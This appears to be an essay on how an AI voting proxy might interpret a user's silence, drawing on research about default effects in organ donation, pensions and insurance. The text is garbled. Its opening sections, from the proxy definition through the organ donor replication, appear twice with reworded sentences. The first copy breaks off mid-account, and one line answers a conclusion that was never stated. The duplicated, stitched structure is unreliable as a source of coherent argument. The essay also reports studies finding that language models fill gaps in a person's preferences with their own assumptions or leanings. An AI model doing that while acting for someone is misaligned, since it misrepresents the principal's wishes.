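# What an AI proxy may infer from its principal's silence under three explanations of default effects

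## Silence, defaults and voting for someone else

An AI voting proxy is an AI system that votes on a person's behalf, based on what it has learned about their views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes one that would track every issue on the ballot, vote on its own when the person's past behaviour makes the answer clear, and ask when it does not. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that language models with extra training on people's policy choices can already predict which of two policies a person prefers about 70 to 77 percent of the time.

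A proxy that votes for someone will eventually face an issue on which that person has said nothing. Research in psychology and economics shows that people tend to keep the option they get by doing nothing, whether it is a pension contribution or an insurance plan. One could infer that a person who has never objected to a law is content with it, and that the proxy should vote to keep it.

Suppose Ana has told her AI proxy what she thinks about taxes and schools but has never mentioned parking. Her city is now voting on whether to repeal a parking rule. The proxy can vote for repeal, vote against it, abstain, or ask her.

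Ana is the principal, the person for whom the AI votes. The parking rule is existing policy, which means it is in force now and stays in force if the vote to repeal it fails. Silence means that Ana has stated no view on the issue before the city, though she may hold one. A default is the option a person gets by making no choice, and the default-setter is the person or body that decides what the default is.

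The parking rule is the default for the whole city, because it stays in place if too few people vote for repeal. Ana's own default is whatever the proxy does with her vote when she says nothing. The people who wrote the proxy's instructions choose that default, so they are the default-setters. If they told the proxy to support existing policy whenever the principal is silent, Ana's default is a vote to keep the rule, and she may not know that this default exists.

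Giving the proxy no instruction is not a safe alternative, because language models tend to fill in missing information about a person's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about sets of rankings. The rankings settled some questions and left others open, and the only correct reply to an open question was that the information did not decide it. The models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy near zero in several settings, usually because they added an assumption of their own. Offering "not enough information" as a choice helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that choice where the rankings did settle the answer. These abstract ranking problems differ from a vote on parking, but in politics a model may fill the gap with its own opinion. *From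 Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that when models voted in a simulated person's long-term interest, their votes on contested issues drifted towards the position they took when given no voter to represent.

### Three kinds of silence

People can be silent in quite different circumstances, and the research on defaults is mostly about one of them, in which a person sees a default, could opt out, and doesn't.

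New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one with the full right. New Jersey made the limited right the default, and Pennsylvania made the full right the default. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) reports that 79 percent of New Jersey drivers ended up with the limited right, while 70 percent of Pennsylvania drivers ended up with the full right. If keeping the default showed a considered preference, drivers in these neighboring states would have to want opposite things from their insurance. That is hard to believe, especially since 53 percent of people in a laboratory version of the choice took the full right when it was their default, and only 23 percent did when it was not.

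Silence can also follow a direct question. When Virginia required people to make a choice about organ donation, more than 24 percent refused to report a preference. Johnson and Goldstein see this as consistent with the idea that forming a preference is hard mental work. Some of those Virginians may instead have had a preference and kept it to themselves. Either way, they knew someone wanted an answer, and an observer could at least ask why they didn't give one.

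Nobody has asked Ana about parking, so she has not left a box on a form blank or ignored a letter from the city. She also could not have opted out of the rule on her own, as a New Jersey driver could opt out of the limited policy by paying more, because a parking rule binds her for as long as it binds her neighbours. That she still lives under the rule is therefore no evidence that she chose to.

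The principal may not have a view for the proxy to discover. Johnson and Goldstein start from the idea that preferences are often constructed, meaning "not yet articulated in the minds of those who have not been asked". On that account, a person works out what she wants partly in response to the question, and the form of the question affects her answer. A proxy estimating Ana's opinion of the parking rule would then be estimating what she would say if somebody raised it, which might depend on how they raised it.

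### The organ donor experiment

The best-known test of defaults in this literature is an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein first published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined having just moved to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up (opt-in). A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they declined (opt-out). A third group had no default and had to choose (active choice).

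Under opt-in, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under opt-out. This 40-point gap is a default effect, the rise in an option's uptake that comes from making it the default. When people had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed, close to the opt-out rate.

The experiment is more useful here than most real-world comparisons because it rules out two explanations for the gap. Respondents could change their status with a mouse click, so paperwork cannot account for it. According to Goldstein's blog, Decision Science News, every participant also read the policy immediately before deciding, so people did not stay with the default because they were unaware of it.

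National figures do not support that conclusion. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that what they call the effective consent rate differed by nearly 60 percentage points between the opt-in and opt-out groups. In an opt-out country, that rate includes everyone who has not opted out, whether they read about the register and were happy to stay on it, disliked the idea but never got round to the form, or had never heard of the register. Saying that they all consent is much like counting Ana in favour of the parking rule.

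The size of the experimental effect calls for some caution. Twenty years later, in *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and a much larger sample. Of their 1,920 American participants, 1,446 answered under one of the three arrangements below, and the rest are counted only in other parts of the study.

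## Silence, defaults and voting for someone else

An AI voting proxy is an AI system that votes on a person's behalf, based on what it has learned about their views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes one that would track every issue on the ballot, vote on its own when the person's past behaviour makes the answer clear, and ask when it does not. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that language models with extra training on people's policy choices can already correctly predict which of two policies a person prefers about 70 to 77 percent of the time.

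Any such proxy will eventually meet an issue on which the person has said nothing. Research in psychology and economics has found that people tend to keep the option they get by doing nothing, whether it is a pension contribution or an insurance plan. One tempting rule based on this finding is that the proxy can count someone who has never objected to a law as content with it, and vote to keep the law.

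Suppose Ana has told her AI proxy what she thinks about taxes and schools but has never mentioned parking. Her city is now voting on whether to repeal a parking rule. The proxy can vote for repeal, vote against it, abstain, or ask her.

Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI votes. The parking rule is existing policy, which means it is in force now and stays in force if the vote for repeal fails. Ana's silence means that she has stated no view on the issue before the city, though she may hold one. A default is the option a person gets by making no choice, and the default-setter is the person or body that chooses the default.

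The parking rule is the default for the whole city, since it stays in force if the vote for repeal fails. Ana's vote has a separate default, which is what her proxy does with it when she says nothing. The people who wrote the proxy's instructions are the default-setters for that vote. If they told the proxy to back existing policy whenever the principal is silent, Ana's default is a vote to keep the rule. She may not know this default exists.

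Giving the proxy no instruction is not a safe alternative, because language models tend to fill gaps in what they know of a person's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models sets of rankings and asked them questions, only some of which the rankings could settle. For the rest, the only correct reply was that the rankings did not settle the answer. The models did much worse on these open questions, with accuracy near zero in several settings, largely because they added their own assumptions. Offering "not enough information" as a choice helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that choice when the rankings did settle the answer. These were abstract ranking problems, quite different from a vote on parking. In politics, a model may well fill the gaps with its own leanings. Fulay,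 Zhu and colleagues found in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) that when models voted in a simulated person's long-term interest, their votes on contested issues shifted towards the positions they took when they had no voter to represent.

### Three kinds of silence

A person can be silent in three ways: she saw a default and stayed with it, she didn't answer a direct question, or nobody ever asked her. Ana's silence is the third kind, while research on defaults is about the first.

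New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one with the full right. New Jersey made the limited right the default, and Pennsylvania the full right. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) reports that 79 percent of New Jersey drivers ended up with the limited right, while 70 percent of Pennsylvania drivers ended up with the full one. Treating staying with the default as a considered choice would imply that drivers in the two states had opposite preferences. That is hard to believe, especially since 53 percent of people in an experimental version of the choice took the full right when it was their default and 23 percent when it was not.

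When Virginia required people to make a choice about organ donation, more than 24 percent refused to report a preference. Johnson and Goldstein see this as consistent with the idea that forming a preference is hard mental work. Some of those people may equally have had a preference and kept it to themselves, but in either case they knew they were being asked for one.

Ana, by contrast, has not left a box on a form blank or ignored a letter from the city. She also could not have opted out of the parking rule by herself, as a New Jersey driver could opt out of the limited policy by paying more, because the rule applies to her as long as it applies to her neighbours. Her still living under it is therefore not evidence that she chose to.

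Ana may not have a view of the parking rule for the proxy to discover. Johnson and Goldstein start from the idea that people construct their preferences, which are "not yet articulated in the minds of those who have not been asked". On that account, people work out what they want partly in response to a question, and the form of the question affects what they decide. If so, a proxy estimating Ana's opinion would be estimating what she would say if somebody asked her, which could depend on how they asked.

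### The organ donor experiment

The best-known test of defaults in organ donation is an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein first published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be donors. One group had to imagine that they had just moved to a state where people were not donors unless they opted in. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out. A third group had to choose without a default, a procedure called active choice.

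Under opt-in, 42 percent of people agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under opt-out, where people were donors unless they objected. This 40-point gap is a default effect, the rise in an option's uptake that comes from making it the default. When people had to choose with no default, 79 percent agreed, which is close to the opt-out rate.

Respondents could change their status with a mouse click, so paperwork is unlikely to explain why they stayed with the default. According to Goldstein's blog, Decision Science News, every participant read the policy immediately before deciding, so they did not stay because they were unaware of the default.

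National figures do not support that conclusion. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that what they call the effective consent rate differed by nearly 60 percentage points between the opt-in and opt-out groups. In an opt-out country, that rate includes everyone who has not opted out, whether they read about the register and were happy to stay on it or had never heard of it. Saying that both kinds of resident consented is much like counting Ana in favour of the parking rule.

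The size of the experimental effect also calls for caution. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,446 Americans, following a preregistered plan. They found an effect in the same direction but did not reproduce its original size.

| Share agreeing to be a donor | Johnson and Goldstein | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
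|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (default: not a donor) | 42% | 62.5% |
| No default (active choice) | 79% | 69.7% |
| Opt-out (default: donor) | 82% | 73.5% |

The gap between opt-in and opt-out shrank from 40 points in the original experiment to 11 in the newer figures, and default effects vary a good deal across domains. This variation matters when inferring people's wishes from their silence. In the original experiment, 58 of every 100 people under opt-in stayed non-donors, but only 21 in 100 chose that status when they had to pick. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 of the 58 would have said yes to a plain question, so an observer who took their silence for a "no" would have been wrong about nearly two in three. The same calculation on the newer figures gives at least 7 in 38, or about one in five. Both estimates treat the answer to a plain question as the person's real preference,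 which the idea of constructed preferences puts in doubt.

Both experiments asked people about moving to an imaginary state. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, let 1,043 Massachusetts residents change their actual donor status. Among the 377 who began unregistered, requiring an answer to a yes/no question produced no more registrations than offering a box they could tick or leave blank. So the large gap between opt-in and active choice did not appear when the choice was real. Kessler and Roth could not test opt-out, because American law does not allow it for organ donation.

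They did find that asking matters. When they raised the subject, 27.1 percent of the unregistered joined the register, and fewer than 1 percent of the registered left it. The first figure may be somewhat high, because the online participants learned the topic before putting in any effort, and reluctant people could drop out at that point. Even so, many people listed as "not a donor" had not settled on that choice.

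Johnson and Goldstein proposed three explanations of why defaults change what people choose. First, people may take the default as a recommendation from the policy-maker. Second, deciding takes effort and can be unpleasant, while keeping the default takes no effort. Third, the default is often the status quo, so leaving it means giving something up, and people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Silence would mean something different under each explanation. For example, a driver might keep the default policy because she trusts the state's advice, or because she never found time for the form.

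### Evidence and permission

Ana's proxy must decide whether her silence is evidence that she favours the parking rule, and whether the proxy may act on that silence as acceptance. Answering one question does not answer the other. Acceptance here means an attitude or act of Ana's that entitles the proxy to vote for existing policy in her name, so a good guess about what she would say does not count as acceptance.

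American organ donation shows that an official can have strong evidence of a person's attitude without having permission to act on it. In a survey that Kessler and Roth cite, 90.4 percent of people supported organ donation and 49.9 percent had registered as donors. Even if every registered person was a supporter, about four in five of the unregistered must have been supporters too. An official guessing a silent citizen's attitude should therefore guess support, but the law still requires her affirmative statement before her name goes on the register. That requirement looks sensible given that only 27.1 percent joined when Kessler and Roth asked, because people who approve of donation may still not sign up.

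In votes on Minnesota's constitutional amendments, by contrast, silence has an official effect that doesn't depend on what the silent person thinks. On 3 November 2026 the state's voters will decide on an amendment about school funding. They can read in the ballot instructions, which appear on the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* page, that not voting on it has the same effect as voting no. Ballotpedia lists three Minnesota amendments that won more yes votes than no votes but failed because they lacked a majority of everyone voting in the election. Some of the people who left those questions blank may well have liked the amendments, but their blanks still counted against them. A proxy's blank would count the same way, so a proxy in Minnesota could not stay neutral by abstaining.

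Ana has made no affirmative statement, and she has had no warning on a ballot paper of what her silence will do. Her proxy might still find that her silence makes it slightly more likely that she favours the existing parking rule. Suppose it does, and that 900 of the proxy's users in the city have, like Ana, never mentioned parking. If 55 percent of them would favour the rule if asked, 495 are for it and 405 against. A proxy that votes for existing policy whenever a principal is silent would cast all 900 votes for the rule.

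## The first explanation: people read the default as a recommendation

Johnson and Goldstein's first explanation is that people take the default as advice. A new employee who is enrolled in a pension plan by default may reason that her employer knows more about pensions than she does, and stay in it. Researchers call this perceived recommendation an implied endorsement.

The phrase can mislead anyone designing a proxy because it doesn't specify who endorses the default. It could mean that the silent person does, having thought about it at least a little and found that she likes it. Or it could mean that the default-setter does, and that the silent person believes this and goes along. An observer learns from her silence what she thinks of the option in the first case, and what she thinks of whoever chose it in the second.

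Two New Jersey drivers might both keep the default, a limited right to sue, for different reasons. One has compared the policies and prefers the lower premium. The other doesn't know which policy is better and assumes that the state picked a sensible one. Their records look identical, but if New Jersey made the full right the default, the first driver would switch to the limited right and the second would keep the full right. A proxy that counted both as supporters of the limited right would be correct only about the first.

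### Would anyone who minded have objected?

The best argument for reading silence as approval is that people who dislike a default will opt out. If they know about the default and can opt out easily, those who keep it presumably don't mind it.

*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2015) provides some evidence for this explanation. In a laboratory game, players had to decide whether a set of nine cards held more red or more black cards. Another participant, the default-setter, saw some information about the right answer and made one colour the default. Players had their own information, sometimes better than the setter's and sometimes worse, and could keep the default or make an active choice. Well-informed players almost always opted out when the default conflicted with what they knew.

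Altmann and colleagues also cite two studies from outside the card game. In one, defaults had no effect on whether environmental economists took part in a carbon-offsetting programme, which the experimenters attributed to the participants' experience. In the other, savings defaults had essentially no effect on people who already had firm plans to spend the money. So when people have a definite view and can easily opt out, staying with the default is some evidence that they don't strongly object to it.

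That still falls far short of approval, as the card game shows. Suppose red and black are equally likely to be in the majority, the setter's information is right 80 percent of the time, and the setter honestly passes it on through the default. A player's own information is right 60 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Altmann and colleagues' model. Her information points to red, and the default is black. The chance that the setter is right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The chance that she is right and the setter is wrong is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Given that one of these has happened, black is the majority colour with probability 0.32 / 0.44, about 73 percent, so she should keep the default.

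An onlooker who saw only that she kept black might conclude that her own information favoured black, when it favoured red. If her information had been right 90 percent of the time, the same calculation would have given black only a 31 percent chance, and she would have opted out. In general, a player who trusts the setter's honesty should opt out of the default only if her own information conflicts with it and is more reliable than the setter's. "Whoever minded would have objected" therefore holds for people who are confident that they know better, but someone with a mild, uncertain objection can sensibly keep it to herself.

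### What people infer from a default

Most of the psychological evidence on implied endorsement concerns what people believe about the default-setter. The main source is *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006), which reports four experiments.

They first tested whether a default reveals anything about the person who sets it. Participants played policymakers and chose a default for organ donation. Those who were willing to be donors themselves, and those who thought other people should be, were more likely to make donation the default. A default is therefore evidence of the policymaker's attitude, at least when the policymaker is free to choose it.

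In the next experiment, participants learned which default some policymakers had chosen and were asked what the policymakers thought. When the default was to be a donor, participants were more likely to infer that the policymakers were donors themselves and believed other people ought to be. This suggests that people read a default as a recommendation. But a participant could infer what the policymakers believed and still think they were wrong.

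McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein then applied the idea to a company retirement plan. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020) recall one of the results in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*. When the company had made enrolment the default, 86 percent of participants thought that more employees would end up in the plan. When it had made non-enrolment the default, 89 percent thought that fewer would. People evidently know that defaults work, but this result doesn't show that they think defaults work as advice, since someone who believed that employees were merely lazy would make the same forecast.

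Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, cite a field study in which about a third of employees who kept the default retirement plan said they did so because they believed it was the recommended option. Altmann and colleagues cite a survey of plan participants in which half of those who stayed with the default gave the complexity of the decision or another problem with information as a main reason. This second figure fits more than one explanation, because an employee who finds pensions confusing has reason both to look for advice and to put off the decision.

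Better evidence comes from people a default did not directly affect. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan, with 3 percent of their pay going into a money market fund. According to *Social Care Insurance*, a review of research on insurance uptake, 86 percent of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan a year after joining the company, compared with 49 percent of employees who had to sign up.

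Inertia could produce that gap without implied endorsement, but it cannot so easily explain what Madrian and Shea found among employees hired before the change. The company did not enrol these employees automatically, yet they also moved towards the new default, which required them to act. A natural interpretation is that they took the company's choice for new colleagues as a hint about what was sensible for themselves. They may also have copied those colleagues or talked to them, which would be a different kind of influence.

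If the older employees read the default as a recommendation, they behaved like the second New Jersey driver, changing what they did when the company's apparent advice changed. Someone who had kept the earlier arrangement because she agreed with it would have had no reason to switch.

### When the inference fails

A person's silence reflects deference only if she notices the default, believes that somebody chose it on purpose, and trusts whoever chose it. Any of these conditions can fail, and in a city vote all three may well fail together.

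Noticing is the simplest of these. Nobody can follow a recommendation she has not seen. Experimenters usually put the default on the page in front of the participant, so she at least has the chance to notice it. Krijnen and colleagues expect people outside the laboratory to think about the setter's intentions mainly in certain circumstances, such as when they are unsure what they want, when the decision matters to them, or when the default has recently changed. They present parts of this list as conjecture, but it seems plausible that a resident rarely asks why her city has the parking rules it has always had.

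A person who does notice a default may doubt that anyone chose it deliberately. In *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, Tannenbaum distinguishes passive defaults, which leave things as they are, from pro-active ones such as automatic enrolment. Both affect what people choose, but evidence suggests people are especially likely to stay with the default under automatic enrolment. Tannenbaum attributes the difference to what each kind reveals about the setter. A company has to decide to enrol its staff, but it may leave them unenrolled because it never considered the question.

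People who deliberately choose a default may still not mean it as a recommendation. Zlatev and three colleagues tested this in 2017 with a game in which one player had to steer another towards a particular option and could choose which option would be the default. Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018) reports that players made the target option the default only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers had expected players to do much better, as had 90.1 percent of the members of a scholarly society for decision research who answered their survey. Daniels, one of the researchers, said that the players didn't seem to think spontaneously about why people might be susceptible to defaults. If real policymakers are like these players, people who read defaults as advice will often see advice that nobody intended.

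McKenzie and colleagues argue that the game was confusing. They gave students a simpler problem, in which the student wanted to have lunch at one of two restaurants and chose between two text messages to a friend. Each message proposed one restaurant and invited the friend to ask for the other. Of the students, 87.7 percent proposed the restaurant they were supposed to prefer. In another version, about which of two courses a university should enrol students in first, 77.8 percent chose the default that served their assigned goal. Most of the rest gave explanations that favoured the opposite order, often because they had substituted their own opinion for the assigned one.

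McKenzie and colleagues also reran one of the original tasks. With the original wording, 38.6 percent of participants chose the default that served their goal, and with simplified wording 61.5 percent did, which is good evidence that the wording caused much of the difficulty. People can evidently use defaults to express what they want in a simple situation, so an observer is often right to infer a preference from one. But a city's parking code is more like the confusing version of the task than like a text message about lunch, and more than a third of participants still chose the wrong default with the simplified wording.

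A setter can also give advice by accident. Krijnen and colleagues describe a field study in which employers let staff choose between starting to save now and committing to start later. Offering both options reduced overall contributions. Employees may have taken the offer of a delay to mean that their employer did not think saving was urgent, an explanation that a follow-up laboratory experiment supported. The employers had presumably meant to encourage saving, so employees who waited out of deference may have followed a view that their employer never held.

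### Trusting the person who chose

Altmann and colleagues tested trust most directly, by varying how much the setter in their card game stood to gain from the players' success. The setter's interests matched the players' completely in one version, matched them partly in another, and conflicted with them in a third.

| Setter's interests | Defaults that honestly reflected the setter's information | Defaults that players accepted |
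|---|---|---|
| Same as the players' | 98% | 90% |
| Partly the same | 75% | 74% |
| In conflict | 56% | 58% |

Players accepted fewer defaults from setters whose interests differed from their own, and they were right to, since those defaults contained less information. The 58 percent acceptance rate in the bottom row greatly overstates how often players followed the setter. With two colours to choose from, a player who ignored an uninformative default and followed her own information would still choose the default colour about half the time.

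Players who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a first, intuitive answer) were more likely to follow a default from a setter with conflicting interests, even when it contradicted their own information. Following a default therefore doesn't show that the setter deserved trust, and a proxy that copied its principal's deference could copy her mistake.

Political loyalty seems to affect how people see defaults. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) told 355 American adults about a law that encouraged companies to enrol their staff in retirement plans automatically. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced the law, and others that the Obama administration had. Both statements were true. Liberals rated automatic enrolment more highly when they read about Obama, and conservatives when they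 read about Bush. For people at either end of the political scale, the estimated difference was a little over half a standard deviation. When Tannenbaum and colleagues did not name an administration, political orientation no longer predicted how people rated the policy.

The result was only just statistically significant, although three related experiments, two of them with officials and mayors, found effects in the same direction. It also concerns whether people approve of automatic enrolment as a policy tool, not whether they would stay enrolled. Still, it suggests that different people could see the same default as sound advice or as a trick, depending on who they think is behind it.

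Distrust can even turn people against the default. In 2016 the Dutch House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to make residents organ donors unless they objected. Krijnen and colleagues report that in the following month, before the bill had become law, the number of people registering as non-donors rose to roughly 40 times its previous level. Some of these people had earlier agreed to donate and now withdrew. Krijnen and colleagues think residents probably saw the bill as an attempt to coerce them and refused in response.

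A less dramatic explanation could account for part of the increase. Under the old Dutch system, someone who didn't want to donate didn't have to do anything. Under the bill, doing nothing would one day make her a donor, so she had a new reason to register an objection she may have held for years. This explanation doesn't work as well for people who withdrew their consent, since they had already said yes. Both explanations make silence hard to interpret, because the change of default either made people object to something they had not minded or led them to register objections they already had.

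Trust is only part of why people stay with a default. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, ran seven experiments on what happens when people learn how a default is supposed to influence them. Disclosure changed how fair people thought the default was, but it didn't weaken the default's effect. The researchers suggest that a default makes people concentrate on reasons for choosing it, and that people don't know how to correct for this. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), in *Communicating Through Defaults*, found that people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. If defaults worked only as advice, people should have followed both equally often. So even when the conditions for deference hold, a proxy can't be sure that someone kept the default out of deference.

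### How a default changes the meaning of a choice

People also use defaults to judge what someone's choice says about her. Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012) had Americans read about a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out system for organ donation and judge how big a sacrifice it was to be a donor there. According to the summary in *Exploiting asymmetric signals from choices through default selection* (Leong, Yin and McKenzie, 2020), participants who read about an opt-in system put donation on a par with leaving half of one's wealth to charity, while those who read about an opt-out system put it on a par with letting someone go ahead in a queue.

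This makes it risky to treat a default choice as a weaker form of an active one. Under opt-in, someone who has not registered as an organ donor may feel she has merely passed up a chance to be exceptionally generous. It would be wrong to count her as an opponent of donation, as it would be for most of the unregistered Americans whom Kessler and Roth discuss. Under opt-out, someone who stays on the register may feel she is doing the ordinary polite thing, and may not think she has made a decision about her body.

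Leong and colleagues found the same asymmetry with lower stakes. They asked 225 students about two friends who each ate a salad at a restaurant. One got it as the default side dish, and the other had to ask for it in place of fries. Students rated how much each friend cared about healthy eating on a scale from 1 to 9. The friend who switched scored 6.92 on average, and the friend who stayed with the default scored 5.31, not far above the middle of the scale. Leong and colleagues didn't check these impressions against what real diners care about, so they could be wrong. But the students' caution seems reasonable, because anyone who asks for a salad wants one, while a person who is given a salad might have eaten fries just as happily.

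A proxy should be at least as cautious with Ana. Writing to the council to defend the parking rule would have been like asking for the salad. Living quietly under the rule is at most like eating what came with the meal, because she could not have changed the rule on her own.

### Could the parking rule be advice to Ana?

If implied endorsement explains someone's silence, she is deferring to whoever set the default because she trusts them. She may not agree with their choice or even know much about it. On this explanation, Ana's silence would support a vote for the parking rule only if she saw the rule as somebody's recommendation and was content to follow it.

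A law is an odd kind of recommendation because people are required to obey it. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan, they can opt out, so it makes sense for them to wonder what the employer thinks is best. But if a council passes a parking rule, Ana may obey it because of the fines, in which case her obedience doesn't show whether she values the council's judgement.

It may also be hard to say whose judgement the rule reflects. Suppose half the council wanted strict limits across the whole city, half wanted none, and they settled on limits near the station. No member would have recommended that rule on its merits. Ana could infer only that the members preferred it to having no agreement, which is little help to someone deciding whether to keep it now.

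Or suppose a council passed the rule in 1985, for good reasons, and no later council has looked at it. The advice would be four decades old, from people who didn't know how the city would grow. The rule's survival could mean that each new council considered and approved it, or just as easily that parking never reached the agenda. That ambiguity makes the rule resemble Tannenbaum's passive default, from which people can learn less about the setter.

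The rule might also be the work of politicians Ana voted against. If the proxy knows this from what she has said about taxes and schools, it has some reason to think she would discount their advice or even favor the opposite. It would be perverse to treat her silence as deference to them. A proxy that counted silence as support for existing policy would make this mistake with every voter on the losing side, for as long as the winners' laws remained in force.

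If the present council put repeal on the ballot, then the most recent official advice is to drop the rule, and a deferential Ana would vote for repeal. The older employees in Madrian and Shea's study likewise changed their choices when their company's apparent advice changed. In that case, a proxy that inferred deference from Ana's silence and then voted to keep the rule would have her following an earlier council against the advice of the present one.

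A law in force could sometimes count as advice to Ana. Suppose the city's transport commission reviewed the parking rule last year, published its reasons for keeping it, and still recommends keeping it. Suppose also that Ana has told her proxy she generally goes along with the commission on technical questions. The proxy would then have a decent argument for voting to keep the rule. But the argument would rest on Ana's statement about the commission and the commission's recommendation. Her silence about parking would add little, and the fact that the rule is in force would add nothing to the commission's report.

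The people who wrote the proxy's instructions also set a default, and Ana might trust them. Suppose the proxy tells her at the start that it will support existing policy whenever she has expressed no view, and she leaves that setting alone. She may have taken the setting for expert advice on how to use a voting proxy. In that case her silence reflects her confidence in the company that built the proxy, whose staff may never have thought about parking in her city.

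## The second explanation: changing takes effort and attention

Ana may also have left the proxy's setting alone because she never opened the settings page. Johnson and Goldstein's second explanation of default effects is that keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it takes time, thought and attention, which together make up the opt-out cost. The term covers several obstacles, and what a person thinks of the default depends a good deal on which one stopped her.

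### Four ways to stay put

In 2002 Texas opened its household electricity market to competition. Every household began with a default supplier and could switch. Imagine four people who stayed even though a competitor was cheaper.

Rosa compared prices and decided that saving two dollars a month wasn't worth filling in a form. Luis knew he had a choice, but found the tariffs confusing and never worked out which one he wanted. Dev picked a cheaper supplier weeks ago. He meant to switch last weekend and now intends to do it this weekend. Kim doesn't know that she can switch.

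Only Rosa considered the default and decided to keep it, and even she thinks the competitor is better. Dev considered the default and rejected it. Luis decided only that comparing tariffs wasn't worth the trouble, which isn't an opinion about his supplier. Kim made no judgement. The supplier could count all four as loyal customers, though none of them prefers it.

Economists draw similar distinctions. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans*, by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, lists opt-out costs, procrastination and inattention as separate possible causes of default effects in American workplace pensions. Luco's study of how people choose pension funds separates the effort of analysing the options (Luis's problem) from the hassle of the bureaucratic process (Rosa's).

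A simple calculation can produce Dev's seemingly irrational behaviour. Suppose switching would take effort worth $60 to him and save him $100 later, and suppose he counts anything after today at half its value. Economists call this present bias. If he switches today, the effort counts as $60 and the saving as only $50, so he doesn't do it. If he switches tomorrow, the effort counts as $30 and the saving as $50, so he plans to do it then. The next day he makes the same calculation and puts it off again. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*, which links retirement records to survey answers, reports that present bias was the behavioural trait that mattered most under automatic enrolment. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, also give it a large role in their savings experiment in Afghanistan.

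Inattention can be a choice, too. Caplin and Martin, in *Defaults and Attention*, point out that when policy-makers make a good option the default, they give people a reason to stop looking and accept it "sight unseen". Their experiment, which measured attention by decision time, confirmed that people do this. Someone who accepts a default this way has some trust in whoever sets defaults, as in the first explanation, but may not know what this particular default is.

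### When speaking up is worth it

A small model helps show what a proxy can infer from silence when speaking up takes effort. Let *b* be what a person would gain from a change (negative if it would make her worse off), and let *c* be her opt-out cost. If she is paying attention, she speaks up only if *b* is greater than *c*. If she isn't paying attention, she stays silent whatever *b* is.

Suppose that *b* ranges evenly from -100 to 100 across the population, so that half of all people would gain from the change, and that *c* is 60 for everyone. If everyone attends, only the 20 percent of people with more than 60 to gain speak up. The silent 80 percent include everyone whose gain lies between 0 and 60, who are 30 percent of the population. So 30 in every 80 silent people, or 37.5 percent, want the change.

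Now suppose that only one person in five attends. Then 4 percent speak up and 96 percent stay silent. Half the population still wants the change, so 46 of every 96 silent people, or about 48 percent, want it.

Before learning that a person was silent, an observer would put the chance she wanted the change at 50 percent. Her silence should lower that estimate noticeably if everyone is attentive, but hardly at all if only one person in five is. In the second case, a proxy that took silence as support for existing policy would be wrong almost half the time.

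The number of silent people doesn't show which case applies. A researcher who saw 4 percent speak up and assumed that everyone had looked would put the opt-out cost at 92, because 4 percent of this population has more than 92 to gain. The true cost is 60, and the silent people with more than 60 to gain never looked.

### What a year of not enrolling means

In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used records from more than 100 American retirement plans and a panel of British workers to estimate that employees behave as if changing their contribution cost them about $250. Earlier estimates were $1,000, $2,000 or more.

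Choukhmane's 2019 draft explains why the estimates differ so much. It compares employees of 34 firms who joined in the year before automatic enrolment began with those who joined in the year after. The default contribution was 3 percent of pay, and the employers added 50 cents for every dollar an employee put in, up to 6 percent of pay. At the end of the first year, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed nothing, while the median employee under automatic enrolment had contributed about 3 percent of a year's pay. Employees who had to sign up seemed to be giving up a lot of matching money to avoid filling in a form, so earlier researchers inferred that they found the form very burdensome.

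However, the median employee who had to enroll herself caught up over three years. Someone who saves nothing in her first year and 6 percent in her second gets about as much from her employer as someone who saves 3 percent in both. She therefore loses little by waiting, and if enrolling takes even modest effort, that is enough to explain the delay. An observer who took an employee's failure to enroll in the first year as a decision against saving would have been wrong about many of these employees.

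Choukhmane's $250 figure includes paperwork, seeking advice, working out the best choice and paying attention, and present bias can inflate it. It combines people like Rosa, Luis, Dev and Kim, which is reasonable for predicting how much people will save but not much help in working out what a particular silent person thinks.

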